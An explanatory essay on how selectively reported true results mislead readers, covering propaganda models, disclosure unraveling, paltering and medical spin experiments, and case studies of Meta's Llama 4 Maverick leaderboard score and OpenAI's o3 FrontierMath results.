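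A group of scientists tries to discover whether option B is better than option A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. Those who favour A learn nothing new from using it. All the scientists then revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should change a belief. A run ends when every scientist has given up on B or every scientist is at least 99% confident that it is better.

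The model also contains policymakers, who start out leaning towards A, run no tests and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist wants the policymakers to prefer A. He sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only the studies in which B succeeded less than half the time. He does not make up any results and has no influence on the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs in which the scientists settled on the truth. In many settings, the policymakers in those runs became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

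Suppose, for example, that medical treatment B works 60% of the time, and a reader knows only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% rate by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with six successes and four failures therefore multiplies the odds by 2.25, while one with four successes and six failures divides them by 2.25.

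By chance alone, about 17% of honest ten-patient studies will show four successes or fewer, 20% will show exactly five, and 63% will show six or more. Thirty studies should thus include about five that make the treatment look worse than a coin toss. If an undecided reader sees only five studies with four successes each, the odds she gives in the treatment's favour fall to about 1 to 58, leaving her less than 2% confident in it. If she had seen all thirty, with a typical total of 180 successes in 300 patients, the same rule would have given odds of about 37 billion to one in its favour. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the first she mistakenly treats the five studies as if nobody had picked them.

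Hearing directly from scientists protects policymakers, but they need to hear from more scientists when the question is harder. Suppose twenty scientists each test the treatment on ten patients per round. If it works 60% of the time, a policymaker has to hear from at least five of them for the evidence to move her, on average, towards the truth. If it works 55% of the time, she has to hear from at least sixteen, because each honest study favours the treatment less strongly and the propagandist has more unfavourable ones to pass on.

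In the main version of the model, which produced those figures, a study counts twice if it reaches the policymaker from both its author and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues also ran a version without double counting. The propagandist had less influence in that version, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the pattern was similar.

Study size matters even more. If each study had 100 patients instead of ten, fewer than 2% of studies of the treatment that works 60% of the time would show a success rate below half, so the propagandist would have little to share. A propagandist who runs his own studies should therefore make them as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 400 or so failures, and the treatment would appear never to work. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour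 the treatment, so he would have nothing to publish.

Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist can often mislead policymakers more effectively by passing on selected results from other people than by producing new ones. This is also cheaper and harder to detect. If the field grows but policymakers still listen to the same number of scientists, the extra research gives the propagandist more results to choose from without helping the policymakers. Journalists can unintentionally have a similar but milder effect. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything.

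An AI developer that publishes its best results selects evidence as the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model does, except that it passes on favourable results instead of unfavourable ones. Suppose two AI models are equally good overall and each is ahead on ten of twenty benchmarks. Either developer could publish a table of ten wins without altering a number. The comparison with the propagandist is imperfect, because the unfavourable results in Weatherall and colleagues' model are all accidents of sampling, while one AI model may really be better at mathematics and worse at law. Adding more tasks to each benchmark would remove the accidents but not the real differences, so a developer could still choose its ten wins.

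### Why silence should not work

This model assumes that policymakers don't consider why the propagandist sent them those particular studies. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real policymakers might learn to allow for this selection. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each put forward a much stronger version of this objection. They argued that readers who know that somebody has selected the results should assume the worst about whatever is missing, so withholding results gains nothing.

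Suppose every developer runs the same well-known test and gets 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but it can't lie. Buyers try to estimate the score, and every developer wants that estimate as high as possible. If all the developers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 60. The table shows that this silence wouldn't last.

| Scores of the developers still silent | What buyers assume about a silent developer | Who then gains by publishing |
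|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | developers with 80 or 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | developers with 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | developers with 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

Economists call this unraveling. Everyone who scored above 20 eventually publishes, even though no regulator requires it, and buyers correctly infer that anyone who stays silent scored 20.

The argument assumes that publishing is cheap, that buyers can trust the scores that do appear, and that they work through the steps in the table or at least behave as if they had. It also assumes that buyers know the developer has a score even if it does not publish it, which is the most doubtful assumption for AI reports.

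Suppose only half the developers ran the test, and buyers can't tell which half. A silent developer may be hiding a bad score or have no score at all. Developers that scored 60 or more will still publish, but those that scored 20 or 40 can stay silent and be mistaken for developers that never ran the test. Buyers' best estimate for a silent developer is about 51. This estimate is reasonable because it is right on average across all the silent developers. But it is 31 points too high for a developer that scored 20, and that developer has no reason to correct it.

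The propagandist benefits from the same gap in knowledge. A reader who knew his method, and knew that scientists had run 100 studies, could work out the truth from how many unfavourable studies he sent her. He would have about 17 to send if the treatment worked 60% of the time, and about 63 if it worked 40% of the time, so receiving 17 would suggest that the treatment was good. But if she didn't know the total, those 17 might have come from 100 studies of a good treatment or 27 studies of a bad one. Trial registration in medicine, where researchers announce a study before running it, helps readers learn the total.

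Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unraveling argument on people in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*. In their experiment, a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. According to the argument, withholding should have gained them nothing, because receivers would have assumed the worst. But many receivers didn't, and both their stated beliefs and their actions suggested that they were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they hadn't been told.

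How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Senders with good news disclosed it, which is the first step of unraveling, but the process stalled because senders with bad news could see that they benefited from staying silent.

Receivers had this problem when they didn't get repeated feedback, and people reading a model announcement usually don't get it either. A buyer may learn that a model works poorly for her own tasks, but she rarely learns how it scored on a test the developer didn't mention, so she has little chance to find out how much a missing result should worry her.

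### Experiments on paltering

When a developer withholds a score, readers have to guess what it was. A developer can also mislead them with a true statement. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this paltering, as in Clinton's statement about Lewinsky, and distinguish it from lying and from failing to correct someone's mistake. *Artful Paltering* reports two pilot studies and six experiments on the practice, mostly in negotiation.

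The most direct test of what listeners believe was a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, planned to develop the land commercially. Each student asked about the buyer's plans. Depending on the condition, the buyer told the truth, falsely said the plan was housing, or paltered by making true but misleading remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

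| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept (average) | Buyer's honesty, rated after sellers learned the plan (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant. Sellers trusted the buyers about equally in all three conditions before learning the real plan, so the palter aroused no more suspicion than the truth did.

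This is strong evidence that a true answer can leave people as badly misinformed as a lie, but it doesn't show how much the palter contributed. The sellers already knew that the buyer ran a residential development firm, so some might have expected housing anyway, and the experiment had no condition in which the buyer declined to answer. The same doubt applies to a later experiment, in which 98 pairs negotiated by online chat. When the researchers had told the buyer to palter, 83% of sellers wrongly expected housing. When they had told the buyer to be honest, 38% still did, partly because a fifth of those buyers paltered anyway.

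Other experiments studied the people who mislead. In one, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could tell the truth or lie outright, and 55% lied. Others could tell the truth or palter, which meant saying something true but misleading about how well the car had started in freezing weather, and 71% paltered. They did so more often even though paltering gave them a 60% chance of a sale and a one-dollar bonus, compared with 80% for lying. Participants also rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie, with each group rating the option it was offered.

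Listeners judged paltering more harshly than the people who did it. When 155 people imagined discovering that a buyer had misled them, those who had heard a palter rated it about as unethical as others rated a lie. They were also no more willing to deal with that buyer again than those who had been lied to. In the chat negotiations, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the sellers rated it 2.8. Developers and their critics may disagree about a benchmark table for a similar reason, since the developer checks that every number is right and the critic remembers what the table led her to believe. In the last experiment, people judged their own palter more harshly when the buyer had asked a direct question. By that reasoning, a system card seems subject to a higher standard than an advertisement, because it exists to answer questions about a model's risks.

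In the chat negotiations, buyers told to palter made 16% more on the deals they closed than buyers told to be honest, but 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% for the honest group. The two groups earned about the same when failed negotiations were included.

In 2023, researchers alleged that several papers co-written by Francesca Gino, who wrote *Artful Paltering* with four others, contained falsified data. Gino denied wrongdoing. The allegations didn't concern this paper, but her co-authors have since given accounts of who collected its data on Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*. Three of them report that Gino was involved in collecting data for only one study, the second pilot, while Zeckhauser answered "don't know" for every study. Todd Rogers has posted that pilot's data online. The co-authors' statements are not an independent audit, but they give no reason to doubt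 the negotiation experiments in particular.

In the second pilot, 52% of 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright that often. The argument about readers does not depend on these figures.

### Favourable framing in medicine

Medical researchers have tested whether the wording of a true result changes what doctors believe. A doctor reading a journal is more like a reader of a technical report than a negotiator is, because negotiators expect the other side to want something from them.

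In medical research, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. It often works by selection. When a trial fails on its primary outcome, the measure its researchers chose in advance as the main one, the abstract may focus on a secondary measure or a subgroup of patients in which the treatment did better. Each reported result can be correct. Spin is common when trials miss their primary outcome. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) found it in 53 of 93 abstracts of heart trials that showed no significant effect on their primary outcome. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 14 of the 22 trials that missed their primary outcome and in 9 of the 46 that met it.

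For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) rewrote published abstracts of cancer trials to remove spin. The trials had no significant primary result, but the original abstracts had favourably spun conclusions. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians with experience of running, publishing or reviewing research to read either an original or a rewritten abstract. The clinicians rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Those who read an original gave ratings 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The averages were 3.6 and 2.9, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

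The effect is small, and the interval nearly includes zero. Neither group rated the treatments highly. But the readers were specialists, and those who saw the spin also rated the trials as less rigorous. They seem to have noticed a problem with the evidence but not discounted the conclusion enough to correct for it.

Spin seems to have a larger effect in news stories, though the materials and readers were different. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin* studied health news, with 300 participants in each trial. In the first two trials, spin raised readers' ratings of a treatment's likely benefit from 5.8 to about 7.5 on the same kind of scale. Those stories covered early studies, done either before any tests on patients or on patients without random assignment, so readers gained confidence in the treatments with the weakest evidence.

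In a trial with a different result, researchers in Japan gave 567 primary care doctors an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. Where an abstract had not properly reported its primary outcome, they added the missing information, so that anyone who read the results could see that the conclusion went too far. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) reports that the doctors then judged the abstracts soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated. The most likely explanation for the difference from the cancer trial is that these doctors always had the main result in front of them, a few lines above the claim. If so, the trial supports De Winter and Kosolosky's view that the position of a caveat affects how deceptive a statement is.

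That result is an average, and many doctors did worse. Of the 286 who read an overstated conclusion, 127 rated its validity 5 or more out of 10. Doctors who had led clinical research had nearly three times the odds of rating it below 5, and doctors who had been qualified for longer were more likely to accept it. Attending a workshop on evaluating evidence made no detectable difference.

However, the experienced researchers also gave sound abstracts lower scores. When the conclusion was justified, half of them scored it 5 or more, compared with about 60% of the other doctors. Some of their apparent skill at detecting exaggeration may have been a tendency to score every abstract lower. Tsujimoto and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and only about 11% of the doctors they invited responded, so the volunteers were probably keener readers of research than most doctors.

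### Readers of AI reports

Selective reporting misleads with benchmark scores in the same way as with drug trials. A reader who treats chosen results as a fair sample will be wrong in the direction the chooser prefers, however carefully she reasons about them. A buyer comparing two AI models is in the same position as the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment, who knew less than the senders and had to decide what the senders' silence meant.

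Rivals and independent testers such as Artificial Analysis can publish the scores that an AI developer leaves out, a check that was missing from some of these experiments. A buyer who consults these sources is like a policymaker who listens to more scientists, so selective reporting should be less effective for public benchmarks and released models. This check doesn't cover tests that a developer labels "internal" or safety tests on a version of the model that outsiders can't use.

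The size of the effect on readers of AI reports is less certain, because none of these experiments used a benchmark table or a system card. Even in medicine, only 2 of the 35 reports covered by a 2017 review, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, had looked at how spin affected readers. Engineers who compare models every month may discount published scores more than oncologists discount an abstract, while journalists and officials, who see fewer announcements and rarely test the models themselves, may discount the scores less.

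The Japanese trial would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could show engineers, buyers and officials the same true scores, with the difference in test conditions stated beside the numbers for some readers and in a footnote or an appendix for others. Each reader would then say which model they expect to do better under equal conditions, and by how much. Another group could see the table with the unfavourable rows removed. Comparing this group's answers with those of readers who saw every row would measure how much the omission misled them.

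## Llama 4 on the chatbot leaderboard: reporting a model that was not released

A score can mislead readers even when its caveat is in the same sentence, where a caveat protects them best. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download, and credited a high score on a popular leaderboard to "an experimental chat version" of the model. Many users thought the score described the downloadable version, which turned out to rank far lower.

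### How votes become a rating

The leaderboard was LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site estimates each model's strength from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. Counting wins alone would be unfair to models that face stronger opponents.

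The method gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi)). It then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into scores, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests against the lower-scored model, and one with a 17-point lead only about 52%.

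The score measures which answers voters prefer. They may choose an answer because it is correct, but also because it is long, friendly or neatly laid out. LMArena offered a second ranking with "style control", which is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting.

The site's rules also gave readers who knew them good reason to think that any model on the leaderboard was available to them. LMSYS (2024), the research group that launched the leaderboard, promised to list only models that outsiders could download, access through a programming interface or use as a public service. Developers could test unreleased models under invented names, but they received those results privately.

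### Meta's announcement and the second model

Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, announced the Llama 4 models in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Al-Dahle praised Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and added in the same sentence, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Elo is an older rating method whose name is still used for scores of this kind. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

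Users soon noticed that the model they downloaded did not behave like the one on the leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many had assumed the experimental version reflected the public release, but the public release did not give the same expressive, emoji-filled answers.

On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the requests, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in them. With style control switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies.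 LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Al-Dahle separately denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality people were seeing on outside services that had not finished setting the models up.

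Early technical problems did affect some results. When Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", its overall score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, though Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50. But neither of Al-Dahle's points explains why the two leaderboard ranks differed, since Meta acknowledged that the high-scoring version was a special one.

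LMArena was also partly responsible. As heise online noted, no rule specifically forbade testing customised models, but the 2024 rules reserved the public leaderboard for models that outsiders could use. LMArena ranked the experimental version there anyway, and readers could reasonably have inferred that it was available.

### What the sentence disclosed and what LeCun alleged

Nine months later, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* paraphrases the rest of his allegation, that the team used different models for different benchmarks to game the numbers. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset" and had sidelined the whole generative AI group.

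Al-Dahle had already disclosed part of what LeCun described, so LeCun's remark is not simply a confession about the 1417 score. Al-Dahle told readers that the score came from an experimental version made for chat. He left out that Meta was not offering this version for download, how much it differed from the version on offer, and how well the version on offer did with voters.

LeCun's remark goes further in two respects. First, "different models for different benchmarks" could cover scores other than the one from LMArena. Al-Dahle had also claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash "across a broad range of widely reported benchmarks", without mentioning a special version. If some of those scores came from other variants, readers had no warning. Second, "fudged" implies that somebody chose the versions to make the results look better than they should have.

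His position at Meta gives the remark some weight, especially since it embarrassed a company where he had worked for more than a decade. However, by his own account he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a rival company after falling out with Meta over its strategy, and he regards language models as a dead end. His statement is good evidence that senior people at Meta thought the results had been improperly presented, but it does not show which other scores, if any, came from a different model.

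### The best of many private scores

The experimental Maverick was one of many models that Meta tested on LMArena that spring. Singh, Nan and colleagues audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published in the same month as Llama 4. From January to March, they collected about 150 contests a day and asked the models what they were and who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, 27 models with unfamiliar names identified themselves as Meta's, compared with ten for Google and seven for Amazon. Including the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, Meta had 43.

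These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. Some of LMArena's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers had no access to the private scores, so their findings show that Meta could have tested 27 models and published only the best result, but not that 1417 was the highest of the 27 scores.

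Choosing the best of many scores can raise a developer's reported score through luck alone. Suppose that N variants are equally good, and that each measured score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The chance that a single score is less than x standard deviations above the true score is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that this holds for all N scores is Φ(x)^N.

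For N = 20, this reaches one half when Φ(x) is about 0.966, which makes x about 1.82. The best of twenty scores therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.82s above the true value. The average overestimate is slightly larger, at 1.87s, because the best score is occasionally far too high by chance. The average is 0.56s for two variants, 2.0s for 27 and 2.25s for 50.

Singh and colleagues calculate that the error, s, is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes when opponents are evenly matched. After 3,000 votes, s is 6.3 points, and the best of twenty equally good variants would score about 12 points above its true score.

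Real variants usually differ in quality, so the best score reflects both quality and luck. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of t, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). On average, the best of twenty scores will exceed the variants' true average by 1.87 times that amount. A fraction s²/(s² + t²) of this lead comes from luck, and the rest comes from the variant's higher true score.

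In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing twenty different variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, apparently from an earlier version.) If each variant received 3,000 votes, a gain of 50 points would require the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, t, to be about 26. Luck would then account for only about 3 of the 50 points, provided that the developer released the winner.

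| | 20 equally good variants | 20 variants that differ (t = 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the best score over the variants' true average | 12 points | 50 points |
| Overstatement if the developer releases the winner | 12 points | 3 points |
| Overstatement if the developer releases an average variant | 12 points | 50 points |

The bottom row is the closest to Meta's case. A developer that tests many variants and releases the best one has mostly used the leaderboard to improve its product. If it advertises the best variant's score but releases a different one, its customers get none of that improvement. Meta's gap may well have been larger than the table suggests, because the experimental version was, according to LMArena, customised to please voters.

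Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They submitted two copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the error. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so two copies would typically differ by about 12 points. The gap still shows how easily luck can change a model's rank when models have similar scores. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it was probably real. It is also about as large as expected if variants differed as much as those in the simulation, although one pair is weak evidence that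 they do.

### Which of LMArena's objections hold

LMArena disputed much of the paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. LMArena ran its own simulation using real votes and identical variants. After 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 variants got a bonus of only about 11 points.

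This objection is largely right about luck. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 identical variants. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 18, but it uses an approximation that overestimates for numbers of this size. All three figures are far below the 100-point figure LMArena was responding to. Singh and colleagues now describe a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, and report the result for identical variants separately. But the 50-point figure still depends on how much the variants differ, and nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 variants differed.

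LMArena also argued that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder quoted LMArena's operators as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a good defence of a developer that releases the variant it chose, but it does not cover Meta's announcement, which used one variant's score to promote another.

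The defence also assumes that pleasing LMArena's voters makes a model better in general. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of LMArena data, and compared each with an older Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the site. The version trained without LMArena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the version that got 70% of its training data from LMArena won 49.9%. On the MMLU exam, the second version scored slightly lower than the first, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

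LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard uses an AI model as its judge and is not the leaderboard itself. The paper's advertised "112%" improvement is a relative gain in win rate on this substitute test. But ArenaHard's rankings closely match the leaderboard's, so the experiment is still reasonable evidence that a developer can learn to please the leaderboard's voters without improving much elsewhere.

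LMArena is right that the bonus from luck shrinks to zero as new votes arrive, but this can take many votes. If a variant wins with 3,000 lucky votes and a 12-point bonus, adding 3,000 fresh votes halves the bonus, and it takes 27,000 fresh votes to bring it down to about one point. The developer's announcement quotes the launch-day score and is not updated as votes come in.

Both sides are partly right about secrecy. LMArena correctly said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But the policy described testing an unreleased model without mentioning that a developer could test dozens at once, which LMArena promised to state explicitly in future. LMArena also said that any developer could use the service, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Cohere, however, had learned of the practice only by asking about something else. Developers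 who were unaware of the practice could not use it, nor could readers allow for it when interpreting the leaderboard.

Tuning the experimental version for conversation presumably explains most of Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. Luck is unlikely to explain much of it. The best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 13 points by chance after 3,000 votes, and in Cohere's test only four models fell within a 17-point gap.

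### Does a disclosure in the same sentence make the inference illegitimate?

Al-Dahle claimed that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on LMArena, and no one has shown this to be false. But readers inferred that the downloadable Maverick was about as good. Even a heise online article about the difference between the two versions summarised Meta's blog post as giving the score of "Llama 4 Maverick".

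It can be argued that readers were to blame, because Meta put the word "experimental" right beside the number, where De Winter and Kosolosky give a caveat the most weight. A careful reader could have asked whether the experimental version was the one on offer. Meta could also say, without contradicting itself, that it never gave 1417 as the downloadable model's score. By Viebahn's test for lying, Meta's sentence would then be misleading at most.

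However, a disclosure has to tell readers the fact that would correct their mistake. In the earlier example of a rival model cut off after ten minutes, the caveat stated the time limit, so readers could see why the comparison was unfair. Here, "experimental" could mean an early build of the same model, a new setting, or a version that customers would receive a few weeks later, so the word doesn't tell readers that the tested model was not the one released. Developers publish results for previews, as OpenAI did for o3, and readers often expect the finished product to perform similarly. "Chat version" is no clearer, because most people try language models by chatting with them.

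The rest of Al-Dahle's sentence also encouraged the inference. Al-Dahle cited the score of 1417 to support a claim about the performance-to-cost ratio of Maverick, the model Meta was releasing. A different model's score would be poor support for that claim unless the two models performed similarly. Readers who trusted Meta to give a relevant reason would therefore conclude that the models did perform similarly, just as the driver in Grice's example concludes that the garage is open.

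In most of the earlier examples, specialists were less likely to be misled because they knew the conventions. But here, specialists who knew that LMArena's rules limited the leaderboard to models outsiders could use had an extra reason to think that the second-placed Llama was one of them.

Because Meta labeled the tested version "experimental", readers had no grounds to conclude that it was identical to the released Maverick. They could still reasonably conclude that the two were similar enough for the score to be informative about Maverick. Meta could have prevented that inference by adding that the version that scored 1417 was tuned for conversation, differed from the downloadable version, and might score much higher than it.

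That conclusion was far from true on the leaderboard, where the downloadable model ranked thirty places lower. The gap in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because many of the scores were nearly equal. The leaderboard was also an odd guide to quality at the time, since it ranked the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the Artificial Analysis index, the released Maverick was level with GPT-4o, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3. Readers were right if they took the 1417 to mean that Maverick was a competent model, but badly wrong if they expected it to be the public's second favourite.

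Meta clearly knew that the versions differed, because it labelled the tested one "Experimental". It is less certain whether anyone there wanted readers to overlook the difference. LeCun's word "fudged" suggests that someone did, but a company planning to hide the substitution would have had little reason to mention it.

### What the leaderboard requires now

In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated for the first time that every developer could test several variants before release. The September 2025 version added that a score based on votes from before a model's release would count as "preliminary" until enough new votes had arrived (LMArena, 2025). Neither version required developers to confirm that the model they released was the same as the one they had tested.

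That requirement appears in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) and applies to a developer that wants a public score before a model's general release. The developer must commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical to the tested one. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the model. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

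Arena's latest rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep these conditions but drop a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A developer could have used that option to give the model on the leaderboard different instructions from the version its customers would use.

Arena's rules now explicitly forbid a repeat of the Maverick case, but they still allow developers to test many variants privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants at, for example, three per developer. Picking the top score among 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 13 points on average, and a cap of three would reduce that to about 5. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It can also list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, and at that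 count, picking the top score among twenty equally good variants would add about 21 points on average. Arena would mark such a score as preliminary on its own site, but its rules don't require the developer to say so in an announcement.

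## OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3: scores that depend on how much computing is spent

OpenAI reported that the version of o3 it tested in December 2024 solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, and customers could not run it with as much computing. When outsiders tested the released model, it solved about 10%.

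### The announcement and the retest

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. It is a set of math problems that typically take specialists hours each to solve. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so guessing rarely works. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported that none of six leading models had solved more than 2% of the problems.

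OpenAI presented o3 in a half-hour broadcast on 20 December. According to Willison's *Live blog* (2024), the broadcast was titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to release o3 shortly after a smaller model due at the end of January. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, then a senior research executive at OpenAI, said o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath in "aggressive test-time compute settings". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the figure as 25.2%.

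Epoch published its FrontierMath test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, and the older o3-mini also did better than o3. Anyone who chose o3 for its FrontierMath score would have done better with one of the smaller models.

Nobody has shown that Chen's claim was false. But Altman had said that o3 would be out within weeks, so viewers could reasonably infer that the product would solve about a quarter of the problems. Chen's remark about computing gave them some warning, though few people outside the field would have known that customers might not get the same settings.

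The comparison with other models was also uneven. Epoch had measured the other models' scores of 2% or less, while OpenAI tested o3 itself with extra computing. Readers who concluded that o3 was a big advance were still right, since 10% is five times the previous best.

### Why the two scores differ

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only guess. OpenAI's explanation was that the model had changed. According to BusinessGhana, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in a broadcast that the o3 on sale was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, so its benchmark results might differ.

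The difference in problems can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, of which the released o3 solved about 29. If all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would score 16% on those 180. Epoch had also published ten problems as examples and left them out of its test. If those ten were also among the 180 and o3 solved them all, its score would rise to 22%, still below 25%. Luck is an even weaker explanation, because the 15-point gap is about four times its standard error.

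The harness may have mattered more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which Epoch changed only the harness on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The harness probably matters more in coding than in mathematics, but tools can make a difference in mathematics too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

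More computing also raises scores, though it is hard to say by how much. Until November 2025, Epoch's harness normally stopped a model after 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-5 scored 25% under that limit and 29% with a limit ten times as high. In OpenAI's December 2024 test on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computing, according to the benchmark's co-founder François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024).

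The released model did much worse on the same benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, and that OpenAI confirmed it was a different model from the December version, with less computing available. ARC Prize used the same private set of tasks both times, so a difference in tasks can't explain the gap. Training may explain some of it, because OpenAI had trained the December version on many of the benchmark's public tasks but had not directly trained the released model on them.

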